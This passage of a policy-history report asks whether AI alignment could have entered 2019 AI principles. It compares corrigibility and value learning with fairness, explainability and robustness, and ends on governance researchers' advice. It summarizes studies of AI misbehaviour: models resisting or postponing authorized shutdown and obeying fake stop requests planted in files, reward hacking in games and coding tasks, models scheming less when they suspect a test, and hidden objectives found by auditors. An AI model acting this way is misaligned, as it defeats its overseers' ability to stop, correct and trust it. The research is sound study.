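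| Part | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Four conditions in plain words; formal models of a shutdown decision | A formal version of all four conditions; an agreed meaning of "shut down" |
| Test | A shutdown test on a small grid | A test for real products |
| Pass mark | None | An acceptable rate of resistance |
| Responsible party | The programmers, by implication | A division of duties between developer and user |

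A regulator could not have made corrigibility a binding requirement. The researchers could explain what they wanted, but an agency could not have checked whether a system had it or told a manufacturer how much was enough. FHI was therefore right to offer interruptibility to the White House as a research topic.

A list of principles is less demanding. Nothing in the research prevented drafters from writing that an AI system must not interfere with people's attempts to stop or correct it. In 2024 the OECD added a clause on overriding and safely retiring systems, though the shutdown problem was still unsolved. In 2019 such a principle would have cost companies almost nothing, because, as Soares and colleagues noted, programmers can easily make simpler systems shut down on command. It was also easy to overlook for the same reason, since a drafter with no interest in future systems would have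 seen little point in a rule that every current product already met.

Corrigibility was not developed enough to become a legal requirement, but that does not explain why the lists of principles left it out. The research papers contained no sentence written for such a list, so a drafter would have had to extract one from a discussion of utility functions.

### What researchers can measure now

Language models can now work through long tasks on a computer, so researchers can test how they respond to being told to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a stop request partway through, and gave the recording to a model to continue. It tested seven models on every combination of 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital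 signature to confirm that the request came from an authorized operator.

On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. The rates varied widely between models. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7% of the time, while Fable 5 always complied. Some models confirmed the signature but carried on. One of them, Kimi K3, postponed a scheduled shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted", which is close to Russell's point about the coffee. The researchers acknowledged that a model's stated reasons do not establish its real motivation.

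Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on those tasks was only 4%, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files. A rule that required only that models stop when told to would favour models that any stranger can stop. A regulator would also have to specify whose requests count and how a model can verify them.

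A good score can also be misleading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the DeepMind grids to text and ran language models on them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the maximum hidden score on the shutdown grid, and an inspector in 2017 would have had only a score to judge by. But the model's written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect.

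These tests mostly measure whether a model stops when asked, and provide little evidence about whether it would deceive people, repair safety measures or build obedient successors. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and calls their evidence weakly positive. Neither study tested for subtler behavior, such as a model concealing its abilities, and the review concludes that the results could still be due to how the researchers set up the scenarios.

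The formal definitions have improved too. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive any authorized update would never change which actions are best. A system with such a goal gains nothing by protecting it. To construct one, Hudson first lets the system refuse updates without penalty, so a detour to disable the shutdown button would waste effort. Each action then gets the score it would have had if the system had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The system therefore does best by taking the direct route and accepting the shutdown. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, this does not reduce performance, and reports that it worked on small grids and, in a simplified form, as an instruction to language models.

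Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five separate scores so that deferring to people always outweighs the task. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary tampered-with system will ever stop being corrigible, although an auditor can check a fixed number of steps. A regulator could therefore ask for a certificate that covers a limited period of operation, but not for a permanent one that holds despite any tampering.

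It is also clearer who is responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building shutdown mechanisms that work outside the model's own reasoning. Under it, the organizations that deploy a system decide when to intervene, and whoever controls the environment the system runs in must reverse its effects when necessary.

There is still no pass mark. Biyani and colleagues report rates of non-compliance but do not propose an acceptable rate. A single figure would be hard to defend, because ignoring one stop request in a thousand may be tolerable in a model that tidies up code but not in one that controls a chemical plant.

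## Value learning: could a regulator have required it?

Value learning is an attempt to give a system the right goal by inferring it from evidence about what people want, whereas an off switch helps when the system already has the wrong one. Value learning was even further from being enforceable than corrigibility was. An inspector can see whether a robot blocks its off switch, but to check whether it has learned its owner's values, the inspector must know what those values are, and watching the owner is not enough to determine them.

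### A boat that never finished the race

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. The aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles knocking them over. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

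Google DeepMind (2020) traced the failure to the common practice of giving a learner small rewards on the way to a goal. Programmers do this because a learner may take very long to find a single reward at the end by chance. If the learner can collect the small rewards repeatedly, it can get more reward by going in circles than by finishing.

Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem, but a regulator who had only the scores would have ranked the program above the human players. OpenAI itself had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability. The case appeared two months after the US research plan listed goal misspecification as a safety challenge, so the plan's drafters had accepted the concept without this example.

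### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method of learning goals from people, assumes that a person acts well for her purposes. The program watches her and works out which reward her actions would maximize. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws. A robot that adopts the goals of someone making coffee will try to get coffee for itself. And someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the backup supplies are.

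They proposed a game between a human and a robot, now better known as an assistance game:

- **Knowledge:** The human knows θ, a number or set of numbers that describes what she wants. The robot knows only how likely each possible θ is. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions.
- **Payoff:** After each step both players receive the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ), where s is the state of the world, h is the human's action and r is the robot's.
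- **Objective:** Both try to maximize the expected total of these rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

The robot's payoff depends on θ, so it does better by learning θ. A programmer does not have to add a separate reward for asking questions or paying attention.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A robot that ignores her should make 50 of each, which is always worth 50, whereas 90 of one kind is worth only 45 on average.

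Now suppose she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. When the robot sees two staples, its average estimate of θ becomes 1/6, and 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75. Two paperclips also lead to a payoff of 75, and one of each still leads to 50. Watching a single move therefore raises the robot's expected payoff from 50 to about 67.

The human also gains by teaching. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and two of them are worth 1.02 to her, against 1 for one of each. But a robot that expects her to make whatever she likes best will respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items and gains her 4.1 on the robot's. So a robot that assumes everything she does directly shows what she prefers will misread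 her.

In a simulated navigation task, demonstrations chosen to teach did better than expert ones across 500 random settings of θ. The main measure was regret, the gap between what the robot achieved and what it could have achieved if it had known θ. The researchers could calculate regret because they had picked θ. An inspector testing a household robot doesn't know the customer's θ, so they can't calculate it.

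The model also has only one human, who knows her own wishes, and those wishes are fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that their method for finding the best strategies treats both players as programmable, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable, including one about cooking from three ingredients, but described real-world value alignment as still far off. CHAI still drew on assistance games in its 2019 reply to NIST.

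### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Someone who never exercises may not care about fitness, or may care a great deal and lack willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), working at FHI, formalized this ambiguity as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's actions depend on her reward (what she wants) and her planner (how she turns wants into actions). A robot sees only the actions that the two produce together.

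Suppose an owner finds yesterday's newspaper on the table each morning, and can leave it there or recycle it. She always leaves it. At least three accounts of her fit perfectly:

| Account of the owner | Value of leaving it | Value of recycling it | How she chooses | What a helpful robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Leave it |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Recycle it |
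| Indifferent, with zero reward | 0 | 0 | Leaves it out of habit | Either |

Observing the owner for another month of mornings would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot can already predict everything the owner does. New situations need not help either, since reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every action the same. Whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

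Scientists usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. That does not work here, because the anti-rational account differs from the rational one by only a couple of minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated than any of the three, because it has to include her biases and explain details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the rational and anti-rational accounts are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language. They only conjectured that realistic accounts are more complicated, though the psychological evidence they cite makes this plausible.

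People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as that hardly anyone picks the worst option on purpose. They hoped that a few such "normative assumptions" would also be enough for a machine to infer what people want.

The theorem is about inferring a person's reward, but the same reasoning applies to a robot under inspection. A robot that tidies properly in a hundred tests may have learned its owner's values, or it may have some other goal that tidying serves during tests. The difference matters because tests never cover every situation, and an inspector wants to know the robot's goal in order to predict what it will do in the situations they left out. To judge whether that goal is right, the inspector would also have to compare it with the owner's values,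 which are no easier to observe. The inspector could ask the owner, but people give different answers about their own values depending on the order of the questions.

Certification is still possible if the regulator makes an assumption. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and assumes that he will drive much the same way next week. An agency could similarly have ruled that whatever an owner approves after a week of use counts as what she wants. But someone would have had to propose and defend such a rule, and researchers at the time had not agreed on a set of assumptions to adopt.

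### Which problems came with tests

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues took a practical approach, setting out five problems using an office cleaning robot as the example. They wrote that people can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to imprecise speculation. This was close to what sceptical officials were saying, and the 2016 US research plan cited the paper.

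| Problem | Example | Test available by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase to clean faster | Small grid |
| Reward hacking | Disables its vision so that it sees no mess | Small grid |
| Scalable oversight | Must decide what to throw out when it can rarely ask | Toy tasks with a pole balanced on a cart |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Small grid |
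| Distributional shift | Uses office methods on a factory floor | Small grid |

Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments rather than finished tests, such as a room with a new arrangement of vases in every round. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned several of the problems into gridworld tests that researchers could run. In the grid for side effects, a program has to push a box out of its way. It loses 5 points on the hidden score for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner, where the box can no longer be moved. But Leike and colleagues left out reward learning and scalable oversight, which they found harder to express as grids. The best set of safety tests of the period therefore included one for shutdown but none for value learning.

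Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind got a form of value learning to work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which behaviour was better. A neural network learned to give the preferred clips higher total scores, and the program trained on those scores while people kept comparing new clips. If two clips have total scores A and B, the network predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^A / (e^A + e^B). For scores of 2 and 1, that is 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, the network adjusts its scores.

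A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On a set of standard robot tasks, the researchers hid the true score from the program, and 700 comparisons worked almost as well as training on that score. Backflips had no true score, so the researchers judged the result by eye and posted videos. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the method would be useful in practice for tasks without a score. Researchers could therefore test it numerically only on tasks that did not need value learning.

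The method also assumed that each answer reflected the person's preference, apart from a 10% chance that she had picked at random. This normative assumption ruled out anyone who systematically chooses what she dislikes, and it was part of the reason the identification problem did not stop engineers. The timing of the feedback mattered too. When the team collected it all at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. An inspector who approved the network's scores at the start could have missed this.

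*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), DeepMind's plan for extending the approach, lists as its first assumption that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". A regulator would have needed to know what accuracy was sufficient.

In September 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a post in which DeepMind's Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided the whole field into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET later defined specification as conveying to a system exactly what its designers want it to do. Robustness means that the system keeps doing it under changed conditions or attack, and assurance means that people can monitor and control the system in operation. The HLEG's draft appeared less than three months after the announcement. The HLEG's final list requires robustness and human oversight, which resembles assurance,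 but has no requirement for specification.

Specification was also the hardest of the three to test. In the robustness gridworlds, the program's own score is correct, so a tester can change the conditions and see whether it drops. A tester can't rely on that score in the specification gridworlds, because it is wrong, and has to use the handwritten hidden scores instead. Leike and colleagues said that finding hidden scores that carry over to other cases was mostly an open research question.

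### Competing definitions of alignment

A drafter who wanted to put "alignment" in a policy text would have found researchers using the word in different ways. MIRI, which had helped introduce it as a neutral replacement for "Friendly AI", used it for the full technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) used it more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. A robot that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them is aligned in this sense. Christiano had no strong view on whether "alignment" was the right name, but wanted some term that separated this problem from others, such as understanding what people want.

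Under that definition, value learning is largely a different subject from alignment. The choice of definition would also affect what an inspection could establish, because an inspector can see the apples but not what the robot was trying to do.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, showed in 2020 that "what people want" is ambiguous as well. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, he distinguished AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. If a smoker tells a shopping robot to buy cigarettes, the robot might buy different things depending on which of these it follows. Gabriel argued for seeking fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, which he thought did not require researchers to discover the true morality first. That is a political task, which a body like the HLEG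 was arguably better placed to attempt than a machine learning lab.

DeepMind's 2025 technical plan for AGI still lists misalignment, where an AI has the wrong goal, and honest mistakes as different kinds of risk. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) introduced the plan in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*.

### Value learning's readiness in 2019

| Part | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
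| Definition | A formal game with one person whose wishes are fixed; several verbal definitions | Agreement on what to learn, and from whom |
| Test | Comparison with a known score in games and simulations | A test for products whose correct score nobody knows |
| Pass mark | None | An acceptable gap between what a system does and what people want |
| Responsible party | The designer, by implication | A division of duties between the designer, the people who give feedback and the user |

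Value learning did no better than corrigibility on any criterion. A regulator could not have enforced a binding rule that a system must have learned its user's values. The usual obstacle was a lack of staff or time, but here part of the obstacle was a theorem.

A regulator could feasibly have imposed a weaker rule, requiring developers to write down the intended goal in plain words, watch the finished system for ways of scoring well without achieving that goal, and report what they found. The CoastRunners boat would have failed this check within minutes. Amodei and colleagues had suggested "trip wires", deliberate loopholes that set off an alarm when a system exploits them. Human feedback was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. But as with corrigibility, none of the papers offered drafters such a rule.

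### Alignment measurements today

Researchers now test directly for the kind of behaviour the boat showed. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems that the group built with 26 types of exploit. The team had more trouble than expected getting models to learn reward hacking through trial and error. It suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry reward hacking from one problem to another, whereas the GPT-OSS family did so much more readily after training on examples. A low rate of hacking may therefore reflect how a model family generalizes rather than the model's goals. A test built from known exploits may also miss new ones.

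Other tests are designed to detect deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that they misbehaved less when they believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to tests, a problem with behavioural evidence that one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

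Looking inside a model can help auditors find a hidden goal. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret goal, exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. The organizers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the goal. Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary commercial model has a hidden goal, so an auditor who finds none cannot tell whether the search missed one.

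## Were fairness, explainability and robustness any better defined?

In 2019 neither corrigibility nor value learning had a pass mark or a test that worked on real products. If drafters left alignment out for that reason, the properties they included should have been better defined or easier to test. Fairness was easier to test, because anyone with the right records could measure it, although researchers had proved that its main definitions conflict. Explainability had no agreed definition. Robustness had an exact definition, but it covered only a small part of what drafters meant by the word.

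### Fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. ProPublica's claim was correct, but so was the reply from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants who received it reoffended.

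Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high risk.

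Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and the tool rates 350 of them high-risk. Those 350 make up 70% of its high-risk ratings, so it also wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.30. In group B, 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 140 of them and wrongly flags 60 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 0.075. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B, although the tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's standard.

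Adjusting the tool cannot remove the conflict. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 0.075 without changing the PPV, the tool would have to miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. Chouldechova analyzed Florida records of 6,150 defendants, in which the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPVs and FNRs, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

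*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. It considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability in each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in each group, and so should non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even approximately meeting all three requires being close to one of those cases. The proof applies to human judges as much as to software.

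More research could not have settled which definition a drafter should choose. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one, and Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The right choice also depends on the use. Chouldechova notes that flagging equal shares of each group makes sense in hiring or university admissions, where the law may require it, but is hard to justify when predicting crime.

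In its draft guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI let developers choose a definition of fairness. In the assessment list, the group asks them which definition applies to their system and how they measure and assure it. The group set no pass mark, but an auditor with a tool's ratings and the later outcomes can check any of the definitions with a spreadsheet, which nobody could do for value learning.

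### Explainability

Researchers mostly wrote about "interpretability". Lipton (2016) said in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the term had "no formal technical meaning". Some researchers called a model interpretable if a person could work through its whole calculation. Others meant that each part of the model had an intuitive meaning, or that the system could justify a decision afterwards, for example by pointing to similar cases. Such a justification need not describe how the system reached its decision.

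The same product can be interpretable in one of these senses and not in another. People often call linear models interpretable because each input has a single weight that shows how much it counts. But a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immune systems.

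Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, likewise found "little consensus" on what interpretability was or how to evaluate it. They proposed three kinds of test:

- give explanations to the people who would use them, such as doctors, and see whether they do their jobs better;
- ask ordinary people to predict a model's output from its explanation;
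- measure a stand-in, such as how few inputs a model uses.

Measuring a stand-in requires the fewest resources, but it depends on earlier evidence that the stand-in reflects what people understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a research program and contrasted interpretability with fairness and privacy, for which researchers already had formal criteria. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reported that several interpretability techniques had since proved technically flawed, though researchers had fixed many of the flaws.

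The EU experts knew about the problem. Their draft calls explaining the behaviour of neural networks "still an open challenge" and says that some of the technical methods for trustworthy AI "do not yet exist". The final guidelines nonetheless say that people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Sabine Köszegi, a member of the group and a professor at TU Wien, said the work had above all made clear that explainability needed more research.

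Part of the reason was that European data protection law had already made explanation a legal question. People were debating whether the law gave them a "right to explanation", and Lipton pointed out that nobody had settled what form an explanation should take or how to prove that it was correct and not "merely appeasing".

### Robustness

The HLEG's draft uses "robustness" for several things, including reproducible results, accuracy, resistance to attack and a fallback plan. Researchers had the most exact definitions for one kind of attack, in which someone slightly changes an input to make the system get it wrong. The draft's example is an image classifier that confuses a school bus with an ostrich.

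Random testing is a poor way to find such failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculated in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching it. Researchers therefore attack the system themselves, searching for inputs that cause errors. But an unsuccessful search may only mean that the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues reported that other researchers soon refuted most papers proposing a defence.

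A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the system's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, produced certificates by adding random noise to many copies of a picture, having a neural network label each copy, and taking the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original picture cannot overturn the result. In its simplest form, the largest change that the certificate covers is:

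R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

Here σ is the amount of noise and q is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a distance on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and q = 0.977, the distance is 2 and R is 0.5. Because q is estimated from a sample, the certificate holds with very high probability rather than certainty.

A change of size 0.5 could alter one pixel by half its range, or each of 1,000 pixels by 4 brightness levels out of 255. A standard photo in this research has about 50,000 pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photos against changes of that size, and for 12% against changes six times as large. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the 49% figure to 56% within a few months.

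These certificates don't cover larger or different changes, such as a photograph of the bus from an unusual angle. Carlini and colleagues called the focus on small changes "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defended it because a system that fails this easy test will almost certainly fail harder ones. An inspector in 2019 could therefore have used the test to reject a product but not to approve one. The inspector would also have needed to know what size of change a product had to withstand, and how often, and no one had decided either.

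NIST listed resiliency and reliability despite its doubts about measurement. In the same plan, it recommended that the government develop metrics and data sets for assessing robustness.

### How they compare with alignment

| Property | Definition in 2019 | Test in 2019 | Pass mark in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Several exact ones, which conflict | Calculations from records of real decisions | None |
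| Explainability | None agreed | Proposed experiments with users | None |
| Robustness | Exact for small changes to an input, loose otherwise | Attacks on image classifiers; certificates against small changes | None |

The HLEG's assessment list is meant for developers and deployers, so they were responsible for fairness, explainability and robustness. They would have been responsible for alignment too if the HLEG had included it.

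Fairness and robustness were clearly better defined than alignment because researchers could test them on real data. Explainability was not, since researchers had at least set out four conditions for corrigibility in plain words and obtained a numerical test result, if only on a small grid. The lack of a way to measure alignment therefore doesn't explain why drafters left it out of the lists of principles.

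Clear definitions matter more in binding rules. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper kept robustness and accuracy as requirements, but it replaced the call for explanations in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines with record-keeping and information for users, which an inspector can check.

### Documented harms

A drafter could defend choosing fairness over alignment without mentioning measurement. By 2016 courts were using risk scores to help decide whether to release or detain people, so an unfair score could keep someone in jail. A group of people had a complaint, and there was a product to examine and a public set of records. The best-known alignment failures involved a boat in a video game and programs on small grids, and an official would have found few examples of people hurt by a misaligned system.

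This is a good reason to put fairness ahead of alignment, but a weaker one for explainability and robustness. The harm from the more famous attacks, those on image classifiers, was mostly hypothetical, although spammers and malware authors do try to fool the software that filters them out. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone had much financial reason to attack self-driving cars by altering road signs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asked researchers who gave security as their motive to describe at least one realistic case. Robustness researchers still had an advantage over alignment researchers, because the classifiers they attacked worked on real photographs.

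One standard example in explainability is close to an alignment failure. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive. The model was good at the task its designers had set, predicting deaths under existing treatment, but doctors deciding whom to treat need to know who would die without treatment.

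Lipton uses the case to show how a model can fail in a new setting, but he also argues that people ask for explanations when a system's formal objective does not match what matters in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim list "mismatched objectives" among the reasons for wanting interpretability, and give the example of a clinical system designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. So by 2017 researchers were already using examples of wrong objectives in medicine to argue for explainability. An alignment researcher could have shown the HLEG the pneumonia model instead of the boat. It had not hurt anyone either, but it was built from real patients' data, and an official would have seen at once why it mattered.

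### Who spoke for each property

The HLEG included properties that nobody had precisely defined by turning them into questions for the developer. It could have done the same for alignment by asking how the developer checks that the system is pursuing the intended goal. The HLEG's draft came close several times. It defines safety partly as ensuring that a system does "what it is supposed to do". In a passage prompted by products that nudge people, it says that systems meant to help a user must support the user's own preferences. Its assessment list asks whether there is a "stop button", but not whether the system might have a reason to keep people from using it.

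The alignment community had only Jaan Tallinn and two outside advisers to suggest the missing question. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 including industry lobby groups, along with ten consumer protection and civil rights organizations and four ethicists. Consumer and civil rights groups had obvious reasons to press for non-discrimination and explanations. Companies already had to sell accurate and secure products, and they knew those demands from product safety law.

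Having supporters did not guarantee an idea a place in the final text. Thomas Metzinger, one of the ethicists, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the job of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included scoring citizens and automatically identifying people by their faces. These were far more specific than explainability and would have ruled out actual products. Metzinger said that industry members pushed to remove the term "red lines", and it does not appear in the final text, which kept explainability even though nobody could say exactly what it required.

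Vagueness therefore did not keep a property off the list if influential members wanted it or would accept it. In voluntary guidelines it may even have helped, because companies could agree to a vague requirement that had no clear cost to them. Better tests alone would probably not have gotten alignment onto the list. A case from a real hospital and a few more members willing to argue for alignment might have done more.

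## Why governance researchers advised waiting and speaking carefully

Governance researchers' advice that it was too early to propose policy may be one reason so few people argued for alignment in front of the drafters. The researchers gave this advice most clearly in 2017, but they also urged people to take jobs in government, and they thought a few proposals were already safe to make, including public funding for safety research.

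### What the researchers advised

In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to study how well policymakers had handled past events resembling the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports his early findings. The most worrying case he studied in any detail was the 2008 financial crisis. Officials had ignored warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. Sinick saw this as a small but significant reason to doubt that policymakers would deal with AI successfully. He also looked briefly at ozone-damaging chemicals, where governments may have acted surprisingly fast. MIRI called the work too preliminary for confident conclusions and did not advise anyone to avoid officials.

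MIRI itself had just moved from strategy research to technical research. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said he had changed his mind at the beginning of that year, largely because of the need to start making technical progress.

Advice to be careful became more explicit in 2017 within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied much of the alignment community's money and staff. That March, *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel 2017) warned the movement about choices it might be unable to undo, such as adopting an explicitly political brand. The paper was about the movement's future rather than AI law, but governance researchers soon applied the same reasoning to policy.

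Recruitment continued in the meantime. In June the careers charity 80,000 Hours published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017), which gave advice on what to study and where to apply. The day before, it had released Wiblin's (2017) interview with Brundage, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, which covered questions such as how to stop an organization from deploying a dangerous system early to beat a competitor.

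The clearest advice to wait came that September from Carrick Flynn, project manager of FHI's AI strategy program. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) reported "a wide consensus in the community" against acting or proposing concrete policy prematurely, and he agreed with it. Twelve people commented on his drafts, including Allan Dafoe, Miles Brundage, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Flynn stressed that they did not necessarily endorse the result, but he was in a good position to know what leading researchers and their main funder thought.

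Flynn made an exception for what he called robust recommendations, and he could think of only three or four:

- fund safety research;
- commit to developing AI for the common good;
- avoid an arms race;
- perhaps set up joint research projects between governments, in fairly neutral countries.

One reviewer thought even this short list might be controversial, and Brundage worried that big new international projects could leak information and politicize the subject. As one alternative, he suggested subsidizing existing developers that opened themselves to inspection.

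Flynn still recommended jobs in government (especially the US federal government), lobbying and political parties, so that people with influence would be ready once researchers had worked out what to ask for. He thought there might then be very little time to act.

Flynn had also been working with Nick Bostrom and Dafoe on what good policy would look like if superintelligence were coming. They wrote a first version in 2016. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities people already have, and tried to avoid taking sides between political ideologies. For example, the prospect might add a fixed amount to the weight each person should give economic equality, whatever weight they give it now. On safety, they proposed judging a policy by how much effort, adjusted for quality, it would direct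 towards making AI safe. They left concrete policies to further work, so a drafter writing a list of requirements would have found little to copy.

In October 2018, two months before the HLEG published its draft guidelines, 80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018) announced a guide to avoiding accidental harm. It warned that the first people in a neglected field have an outsized effect on the field's reputation and on early decisions that may be hard to change. It gave reducing extinction risk as its example of such a "fragile" field. The charity also expected that the people most likely to heed the warning would be cautious ones, who needed it least.

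### Early rules may be hard to undo

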